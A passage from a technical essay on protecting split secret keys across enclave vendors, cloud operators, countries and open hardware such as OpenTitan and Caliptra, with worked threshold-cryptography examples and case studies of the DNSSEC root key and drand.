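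The limit on shares per vendor has to count every share that the vendor's machines have received since the last refresh, even if those machines have since left. This is because a fake enclave won't erase its share when it leaves, as a genuine one does. If AMD machines switched from holding the first share to holding the second without a refresh in between, someone with AMD's stolen signing key could collect both.

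The limit also doesn't help when the holders release a whole key to one machine, so they still need a list of approved processors. They should require AMD's ordinary attestation key for this, because VLEK certificates don't identify the chip.

### Public logs of firmware and certificates

A secret order for a vendor to sign something works only if nobody notices the extra signature. Websites faced a similar problem with false certificates, so major browsers now reject a certificate without evidence that a public log has recorded it. Anyone can search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

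Such a log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so that nobody can remove or change an entry without changing the hash at the top. Proving that one certificate is among a million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. A key holder could easily check this proof before sending a share.

Enclave vendors could log their firmware as Apple logs its Private Cloud Compute software, but a log would be less useful for AMD's current chips. Their attestations identify the security processor's firmware by version number rather than by hash, so if AMD signed a second, altered release under the same number, the attestation would look the same. Shen and Qin suggest deriving the attestation key from the firmware's contents as well, but AMD could then no longer issue several releases under one security version or let newer firmware attest as an older version.

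Dohrmann (2024) notes in *All Your Secrets Belong To Us* that AMD has published parts of the security processor's firmware, and he found several flaws in it. Publishing the code helps outsiders find mistakes, but it can't show that a particular server runs it. Unmitigated Risk calls on vendors to publish signed reference measurements for every release and reports that few do.

A log of machine certificates would include those issued for invented machines, but outsiders couldn't tell from an entry whether the chip exists. Cloud companies could declare which chips they own, much as in Proof of Cloud, and key holders could reject undeclared chips. Some cloud companies would object, since they adopted the VLEK to avoid identifying their chips.

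The vendor also shouldn't be the only one to run its log, because under a secret order it could show one version to the key holders and another to everyone else. The holders can catch this by comparing the log's top hash with one another and with outside organisations.

### Signature algorithms that vendors share

Share limits and logs don't help if an attacker can forge signatures without a signing key. AMD and Intel both sign their attestations with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method. An attacker with a general way to break elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could provide, would be able to forge both vendors' attestations.

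Vendors could reduce the shared risk by signing each attestation twice, once with ECDSA and once with a method based on different mathematics, such as hash functions. Even if vendors don't do this, key holders who approve a machine in person can record a second public key that its enclave created with a different algorithm, and also require a signature from that key.

The same applies to the encryption of shares in transit, which often uses elliptic curves. An attacker could record the traffic today and decrypt it once a method of breaking that encryption exists. If the recording contains k shares from the same refresh period, the attacker can then rebuild the secret, even if the shares have since been refreshed. The holders can prevent this in software by adding a second layer of encryption that doesn't depend on elliptic curves.

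## Spreading shares across operators and countries

A government doesn't need to forge signatures if it can order the share holders to hand over their shares. Choosing holders in several countries makes this harder. Two long-running systems already spread shares across countries, though without enclaves. One relies on people to protect the backup of the internet's most important signing key, and the other relies on ordinary servers to produce public random numbers.

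### Seven people and the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the addresses of computers. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that an attacker can't substitute a false address, and the chain of signatures leads up to a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the internet naming body ICANN, manages this key as part of the IANA functions and keeps it in hardware security modules at two American facilities, one in Virginia and one in California.

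IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds. Each facility has its own seven outsiders, called crypto officers, and activating a hardware security module takes three of them. If every module failed, PTI would restore the root key from an encrypted backup. The key to that backup is split among seven other outsiders, the recovery key share holders, and any five of them can reconstruct it.

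IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists two current share holders under the United States and one each under New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. No single government could compel five of them. A speaker in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) explained that even five holders acting together would get only the decryption key, because the backup stays in the facilities.

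Four of the seven shares have passed to new holders since 2010. IANA, which has 12 people in reserve, picks successors from volunteers with no direct affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each holder has to prove every year that they still have their share.

This spread gives much less protection against the United States than the list of countries suggests, because all the working copies of the key are there. The crypto officers hold only the keys to safe deposit boxes inside the facilities, and the boxes contain the modules' smart cards. If the officers can't attend, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows PTI to drill the boxes open. The cards all have the same PIN, which is published in the policy. An American court could therefore, in principle, order PTI to use the root key without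 any officer's help. PTI would have to film this, so the main safeguard is that people would find out.

The United States could also block a recovery. Share holders have to bring their cards to one of the facilities, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, so at least three foreigners would have to enter the country. If too few holders can come, PTI generates a new root key and publishes it. Replacing the key wouldn't help the owner of encrypted data, since a new key can't decrypt old files.

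### The League of Entropy

The League of Entropy is a group of organisations that publish random numbers for anyone to use, for instance in lotteries or blockchains. Their software, drand, gives each node a share of a signing key. Every few seconds, the nodes sign the current round, and a threshold number of their partial signatures are combined into one signature, which provides the random number. Anyone who collected enough shares could calculate all future numbers.

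The threshold has to be more than half of the nodes, according to drand's security documentation. The network relaunched in July 2020 with nine nodes and a threshold of five (drand, 2020). By mid-2023 it had 21 nodes and a threshold of 11, according to *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*, an announcement by Randamu, which develops the software.

League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* lists 24 partners. Eight are at least partly in the United States, six are in Switzerland and three are in China. The rest are in Singapore, Germany, South Africa, Portugal, Britain, Chile and France. If each partner had one share, the threshold would be 13. No single country would reach it, but the United States and Switzerland together would have 14. The actual distribution of shares is less clear, because some partners may only relay the random numbers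 and others run several nodes. drand's *Join us as a partner!* gives the number of organisations as 15.

New members first prove themselves on a test network. The League then admits them by resharing, which gives a new group new shares of the same key. Each old holder multiplies its share by its weight and splits the result among the new members. Each new member adds up the pieces it receives to get its new share. In the earlier 2-of-3 example modulo 17, the first and third holders' weighted shares are 7 and 4, which add up to the secret, 11. Suppose the first holder picks the line 7 + 2x and the third picks 4 + 5x. The first new member receives 9 from each, which add up to 18, or 1 modulo 17. The second receives 11 and 14, which add up to 25, or 8 modulo 17. The new shares lie on the line 11 + 7x, so the secret is still 11, although nobody has rebuilt it.

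The League planned a resharing every quarter in 2026, as described in League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*.

drand's worst known flaw was in its resharing software. McClurg (2025) explains in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* that one operator could send commands to other members' nodes as if they came from those nodes' own operators. A rogue operator could have expelled members one resharing at a time and lowered the threshold until its own nodes were enough to recover the key. The flaw was in the software from June 2024 until February 2025. McClurg says an attack would have been immediately obvious and that none happened on any major network. The member who found the flaw was writing a separate implementation of drand in another programming language, which is a good argument for having more than one implementation.

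Shares can also disappear without an attack. In February 2024, drand's test network stopped for about 45 minutes (McClurg, 2024, *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*). It had begun with 12 nodes and a threshold of seven. Two nodes failed to complete the key generation, a third missed an upgrade, and a new employee overwrote the key of a fourth. That left eight nodes, and connection errors during another upgrade then brought the number below the threshold.

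### What governments can order

Almost any government can seize a server on its own territory. Governments can also give companies orders that often apply wherever the server is.

| Power | Why it applies | What it can require | Can the recipient tell others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and seizure, in almost every country | The machine is there | The machine itself | Depends on the country |
| US CLOUD Act (2018) | The company is under US jurisdiction | Stored data, in any country | Yes, unless a court forbids it |
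| US foreign intelligence orders | The company is under US jurisdiction | Technical help with surveillance | No |
| UK technical capability notice | The company serves users in Britain or runs a system there | A lasting ability to give access | Only with permission |
| Australian technical capability notice | The company serves users in Australia | Similar, but no "systemic weakness" | Only in limited cases |
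| China's National Intelligence Law (2017) | The organisation or citizen is Chinese | Support for intelligence work | No |

The US CLOUD Act requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if they store it abroad. The act doesn't require them to be able to decrypt it, so a cloud company could argue that it doesn't control a share it can't read inside an enclave. No court appears to have ruled on this. TEE.fail weakens the argument, because a company that owns the server could extract keys from it with a $1,000 device.

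The British power has had its most public test against Apple. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to iCloud data on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the data. In February 2025, the Washington Post revealed that the British government had given Apple a notice demanding that it keep the ability to read this data, and Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that month. American politicians objected strongly. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain lost that fight in 2025 and then narrowed its demand to British users, which Apple is also challenging.

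Until November 2026, the British government refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November, a tribunal confirmed that one did (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judgment, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026), also covers a complaint by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

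Britain demanded the capability to get access even though Apple had no keys to hand over. This is worrying for split keys because a company that splits a key so that it can't comply with an order might be ordered to stop splitting it.

A holder who receives a secret order to hand over a share can't tell the others to refresh theirs. If three holders each receive one, each may believe that the secret is still safe. Some companies publish a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it when one arrives. This is probably not legal everywhere. Refreshing on a fixed schedule, as drand does, is more reliable because a share that one holder has given up expires without anyone having to disclose the order. It doesn't help if the orders all arrive in the same refresh period or also cover future shares.

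### Three American clouds and the alternatives

Signal designed a 3-of-3 split across Azure, Google Cloud and AWS. The three operators are all subject to American law, as are Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Moving the machines to Frankfurt would leave the companies under American law and also let German authorities seize the machines.

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" clouds to European customers who worry about this. These differ mainly in who owns them.

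| Cloud | Owner | Exposure to US orders | Enclave vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud, Germany | Amazon | Through the parent company | American |
| S3NS and Bleu, France | Thales controls S3NS; Orange and Capgemini own Bleu | Indirect, since Google and Microsoft supply the software | American |
| OVHcloud, France | Mostly its French founders | Through its American business | American |
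| Chinese clouds with Hygon processors | Chinese companies | Little, but fully exposed to Chinese orders | Chinese |

European staff and a German subsidiary may make an American order harder to carry out, but they don't change who controls the company. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

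European ownership doesn't fully protect against this either. In 2025, an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud's French parent company to hand over customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia, partly because the company does business in Canada. A small operator with customers and staff in only one country would be a safer choice to hold a share in this respect, though its security may be weaker.

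Hygon's CSV, which TeeDAO used, is the main alternative to American enclaves. An owner can give a Hygon machine one share without trusting the Chinese government, as long as China is unlikely to pool its share with the United States. But China could then demand that share and would have one fewer to steal. Hygon's connection to AMD's design also makes it more likely that chips from both companies have the same flaws.

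### Placing five shares

Suppose an owner wants a 3-of-5 split in which no vendor, operator or country holds three shares. The placement below meets this limit if only the operators' countries count. The round-trip times are rough values from a server in Frankfurt.

| Share | Enclave vendor | Operator | Country | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMD | Swiss hosting company | Switzerland | 8 ms |
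| 2 | Intel | French hosting company | France | 10 ms |
| 3 | Amazon | AWS | United States | 90 ms |
| 4 | AMD | Brazilian hosting company | Brazil | 200 ms |
| 5 | Intel | Japanese hosting company | Japan | 230 ms |

The server contacts all five holders and waits for the third answer, which takes 90 ms. Two-round threshold signing would take about 180 ms. For availability, assume that each holder is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others. The next table compares this placement with three American clouds in Frankfurt.

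| Arrangement | Governments that must order operators | Delay per round | Out of service per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3, three American clouds | 1 | 2 ms | 11 days |
| 3-of-5, as above | 3 | 90 ms | 5 minutes |
| 4-of-5, as above | 4 | 200 ms | 9 hours |

The 3-of-5 split is better than the three American clouds on everything except delay, which hardly matters for a key that a server needs only at start-up. But the owner has to deal with five companies, some of which may have little experience with enclaves.

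The limits hold only against one kind of attack at a time. An American agency with a working exploit for Intel's enclaves could take shares 2 and 5, then order AWS to help it get share 3. A threshold of four would stop this combination, but someone with exploits for both Intel and AMD would still get four shares.

All five enclaves are also American-made, so the operators in Brazil and Japan might install firmware signed under a US order as a routine update. To keep the United States from getting three shares this way, the owner could use at most two American enclaves. Two Hygon machines in China could hold two more shares, and a smart card in a European bank vault could hold the fifth, like a root-key share. But the United States would then need the help of only one European country to reach three shares. Allies often cooperate, while there is no publicly known case of a secret order to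 an enclave vendor, so the first placement is probably better for most owners.

With either placement, a server that rebuilds the key is still under the law of a single country, like the root key's American facilities.

### Allies, developers and lost shares

Governments have made cooperation easier. Under an agreement in force since 2022, British and American authorities can demand data on serious crimes directly from providers in the other country. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation gives its members a similar power over providers elsewhere in the EU. The United States also has treaties on criminal evidence with each of the other four countries in the example, though these are slower. The five-country split therefore protects mainly against a government acting alone or in secret, and less against a criminal investigation that the other governments support.

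A government can also bypass the holders and compel the developer of the program that runs in all five enclaves. If that developer can install new code everywhere, one order is enough. drand's nodes are in many countries, but according to Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography*, a single Swiss association maintains the software. Requiring each holder's approval for an update helps only if the holders have the time and expertise to read the code. The owner of the secret needs a similar restriction, because if the holders release the key whenever the owner asks, a government only has to compel the owner.

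Finally, spreading shares widely makes it easier to lose track of them. Suppose each of the five shares has a 0.1 probability of disappearing each year, through bankruptcy, sanctions or carelessness. If nobody checks for five years, the owner loses a 3-of-5 secret with probability 0.33. If the owner inventories the shares every year, as with the root key, and reshares the secret to replace any that are missing, the five-year probability falls to 0.04.

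## Open hardware as an additional place to keep a share

In the five-country example, every share was in an enclave of American design, because few companies elsewhere make enclaves for servers. But a share doesn't need a server-class processor. It is a few dozen bytes long, and even a smartcard can do the short calculation needed to use it. So the owner can also consider much simpler hardware, including chips whose designs anyone can read.

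### Myst and its 120 smartcards

In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) describe Myst, a device for guarding keys built from 120 smartcard chips. They worried that someone in a chip's supply chain could add a back door that no test would reveal, so they put the chips in 40 groups of three, with each chip in a group from a different manufacturer. The chips create the key by distributed key generation. Each group holds a 3-of-3 split, so the key stays secret as long as one of the three manufacturers' chips is sound.

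The chips use their shares to decrypt a message in the same way that the key holders released a model's data key in the earlier example. Decryption took 119 milliseconds, and using ten chips instead of one added less than 1% because they work in parallel. Signing took 517 milliseconds, partly because the cards' standard software gave programmers little access to the fast arithmetic hardware. All 40 groups together performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second, so smartcards from 2017 would be fast enough to help start a model server.

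Each chip derives the random number for a signature from a counter and rejects any count it has already used, because reusing a random number can expose the chip's share of the key. A chip's part of a signature has the form r − cx, where r is the random number, x is the chip's share and c depends on the message. Suppose x = 11 and r = 3, modulo 17. The chip returns 10 for c = 4 and 5 for c = 6. The difference, 5, equals 2x modulo 17, so x must be 11. A smartcard keeps the counter inside the chip, where the host can't roll it back.

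The paper's security proof for the signing method covers only a fixed number of signatures, and cryptographers have since broken similar methods by opening many signing sessions at once. A new version should use FROST, which prevents that attack.

Mavroudis and colleagues assume that an attacker can't breach every manufacturer's supply chain. They also trust the operator to choose diverse chips, and they trust the developer of the program that runs on all of them. They calculate the risk by multiplying the manufacturers' failure probabilities, which requires the failures to be independent, and smartcard failures aren't always. In October 2017, two of the Myst researchers and their colleagues disclosed ROCA, a flaw in an Infineon software library that produced weak RSA keys in cards and security chips that many companies sold under their own names.

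One bad manufacturer also has chips in all 40 groups. It can't learn the key, but it can stop every group at once.

### What OpenTitan and Caliptra make public

OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their circuit designs, which smartcard makers usually keep secret. Both are roots of trust, small security processors that check a machine's software as it starts and sign a record of what is running. OpenTitan is a separate chip, while Caliptra is a block that companies build into their own processors.

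Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first OpenTitan chips were on sale in Chromebooks. Google expected to use them in its data centres later in the year, but it is unclear whether it has started. The project publishes the chip's logic, its firmware and more than 40,000 tests. The manufacturing process and some analog parts remain secret. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company with factories in Taiwan and Singapore, makes the chip, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025).

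OpenTitan's permanent start-up code accepts the next program only if the "Silicon Creator", the organisation responsible for the chip, has signed it. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mjolnir* that this second program then checks the owner's signature on everything else. An owner can therefore install their own program for holding a share. They can also record the chip's public key when the chip arrives and stop relying on the Silicon Creator's certificate, though they still rely on the Silicon Creator's firmware.

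AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project. The logic and firmware are open, but each chip company handles its own manufacturing, analog parts and protection of the physical layout.

The chip company also signs each chip's identity certificate, so there is no single root key for all Caliptra chips. An owner can permanently add random data to a new chip, and Caliptra then derives a second identity from that data. Someone who copied the chip's factory secret before delivery can't derive this second identity. The owner has to register it securely on arrival and then accept only registered identities. This would also stop a thief with the vendor's signing key from adding fake machines. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification that will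 let cloud companies and their customers install their own certificates in a standard way.

Caliptra 2.0 already has the double signatures suggested earlier, with ECDSA and with ML-DSA, a method designed to resist quantum computers.

Dark Reading's *Chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon* (2024) gave 2026 as the expected date for the first chips with Caliptra. MacDonald and colleagues report that Caliptra now ships in production, and Axiado describes a server control chip that contains it. AMD has committed to using Caliptra in server products, and Google and Microsoft in their own cloud chips, but public accounts rarely specify which processors already have it.

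Caliptra is a poor place for an additional share. Chip companies are supposed to use its code unmodified, so an owner can't simply install a program on it. A share in a Caliptra block inside an AMD processor should also count towards AMD's limit, because the chip and its certificate are both AMD's.

### Flaws in the open designs

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes an audit in which two consultants spent 30 person-days testing an early version of Caliptra and found 26 vulnerabilities. The developers fixed all of them before publication.

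AI has since made such searches much less work. MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a set of AI agents that read a root of trust's code, look for flaws and write tests to reproduce them. Maintainers of Caliptra, OpenTitan and the related firmware project OpenPRoT confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs. There may be fewer distinct bugs, because some findings come from repeated scans of the same code. Some are missing safeguards rather than flaws that an attacker could exploit directly.

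More bugs probably remain, because when the same AI model scanned Caliptra's main firmware five times, 16 of the 25 issues it found appeared in only one scan. One bug the developers already knew about let unprivileged software issue commands meant for privileged callers, which could give it access to arbitrary memory. Developers can fix firmware, but flaws in the permanent start-up code or the circuits stay in every chip already made.

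Anyone, including attackers, can run such a search on published code. The developers have a head start if they search before manufacturing, and three projects already run Mjolnir on proposed changes.

Other flaws concern power use. Chip designers often protect a secret by masking it, splitting it into random shares inside the chip so that its power use reveals less. Caliptra's accelerator for post-quantum cryptography, Adams Bridge, masks only part of its work. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) explains that the accelerator relies on shuffling the order of other steps. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) cites a successful power-analysis attack on the version in Caliptra 2.0, and a separate review that found the weakness by reading the published logic. Because the logic is open, outsiders could have done that review before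 anyone made a chip.

OpenTitan has had more physical testing than most new chips. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes laser and side-channel attacks on production chips but doesn't list specific flaws. The laboratory worked with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, and the test tools are public, so others can repeat the work. *Chypothermia* (2026) targets the AES key in a reduced version of OpenTitan by stopping the clock, which keeps the secret value constant while the attacker measures it. That version ran on a reprogrammable test board, so the experiment doesn't show that the production chip is vulnerable.

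### RISC-V enclaves

Neither root of trust can run a model or a large program. RISC-V enclaves are more like the enclaves from Intel and AMD. RISC-V is an open instruction set (the list of commands a processor understands). Any company may use it and still keep its chip's design as secret as Intel does.

Keystone, which Xu and colleagues list among research enclaves, is open-source software that began at Berkeley. Its security monitor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system, uses a standard RISC-V feature to block access to an enclave's memory. The monitor also signs attestations, but the chip's maker has to supply and certify the key. The public specification for the RISC-V confidential computing extensions, known as CoVE, defines a similar arrangement for whole virtual machines but doesn't include a chip design.

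Neither encrypts memory by itself, so unless the chip does, an attacker with an interposer could read an enclave's data without building the dictionary that TEE.fail needed. Keystone can avoid this by keeping a small enclave entirely in on-chip memory, which is large enough for a share but far too small for a model.

A flaw in the processor can also undermine the monitor. GhostWrite, a flaw disclosed in 2024 in a RISC-V processor from T-Head, let ordinary programs write to any physical memory address.

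No large cloud company appears to rent out RISC-V servers with either kind of enclave. The closest sign of progress is that Rivos, a developer of RISC-V server chips, set up an integrated version of OpenTitan in October 2025, according to OpenTitan's timeline. For now, these enclaves are suitable for experiments, and a developer who wants a second vendor to run a model still needs other hardware.

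### Whether the chip matches the design

A buyer can read OpenTitan's logic but can't see whether the chip matches it. Attestation doesn't help, because it measures the firmware, not the circuits. Examining a chip under a microscope destroys it and gives little evidence about the next one. Even the largest buyers find this difficult. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that speakers from Google and Microsoft said cloud companies must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone.

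With Myst's approach, two unrelated factories could make OpenTitan chips that each hold one share, so a back door from one factory would expose only one share. But both chips would have any flaw in the published design. Mavroudis and colleagues note that chips from a single design company likewise protect only against tampering during manufacture. Two OpenTitan chips should therefore count as one vendor when the owner limits shares per design.

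### The same block in every vendor's chips

Caliptra could make it harder to find independent vendors. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. If AMD and NVIDIA both use Caliptra, a flaw in its permanent code could let an attacker forge attestations for both companies' chips, even though each company has its own signing keys.

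In *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) argues that consistency is an advantage because it lets the industry concentrate on strengthening one design. This is a good argument for someone who relies on a single vendor, but a much weaker one for someone who splits a key across vendors.

Suppose three vendors each have an independent 0.1 probability of being broken, so a 3-of-3 split is broken with probability 0.001. They then all adopt a common block, and the extra scrutiny it receives halves each vendor's total risk to 0.05. But 0.01 of that risk comes from flaws in the common block, which break all three vendors, so the split's risk rises to about 0.01, ten times what it was. These numbers are invented, but the split becomes less safe whenever the shared risk is larger than the split's original risk.

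Using OpenTitan alongside Caliptra doesn't completely avoid the problem of shared components, because Caliptra already reuses parts of OpenTitan, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment*. Both designs are public, so an owner can check which parts they share. An owner can't do this for Intel's and AMD's own security processors, which may also have suppliers or components in common.

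### Holding a share or approving a release

The established alternative is a hardware security module (HSM), like those that protect the internet's root key. Banks and certificate services have long used HSMs. Their designs are usually closed, and an owner who needs an unusual threshold method depends on the manufacturer to support it.

| Hardware | Can it hold an additional share? | Can it run a large model? | Who certifies it? | Availability in late 2026 |
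|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Yes, with the owner's program | No | Silicon Creator | In Chromebooks |
| Caliptra | Not as a separate vendor | No | Maker of the surrounding chip | In some data-centre chips |
| Keystone and CoVE | Yes, on a suitable chip | Not on current hardware | Chip maker | Mainly research |
| Conventional HSM | Yes, if it supports the method | No | HSM maker | Widely sold |

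Certification helps, but a certified device can still be flawed. Mavroudis and colleagues note that faulty random numbers in Taiwanese citizens' smartcards let researchers break 184 keys.

Microsoft puts its own HSM chip in every new Azure server, whereas servers reach central HSM clusters over the network (Kelly 2025, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*). Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency open sourcing the Azure Integrated HSM* reports that the chip's firmware is now public and that an industry group will also work on its hardware. The chip is meant to keep keys out of the server's memory even while they are in use, which would protect a signing key from an interposer on the memory bus. But Microsoft is both the vendor and the operator, so keeping a share on the chip doesn't add an independent operator if another share is already on Azure.

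OpenTitan chips and conventional HSMs are more useful as additional places to keep shares outside the cloud. In the five-country split, an attacker with exploits for both AMD and Intel got four shares. If one of AMD's shares moved to an HSM and one of Intel's to an OpenTitan chip, the same attacker would get only two of the three shares needed. Neither device needs to keep its share in external memory, so the memory-bus attacks that work on Intel and AMD servers wouldn't expose that share.

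Either device could also be one of the holders that check a server's attestation before releasing a model's key. A small chip may need outside help to learn the current date, which it needs to reject expired revocation data. If it trusts the host's clock, the host can make expired data look current. It is simpler for the device to stay offline until a new server needs to start, as other key holders can.

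For most owners, an HSM is the better choice for the first share kept outside an enclave, because they can buy one with support and don't have to write its firmware. An OpenTitan chip makes sense for holding an additional share, where a mistake in the program the owner writes for it would expose only that share.
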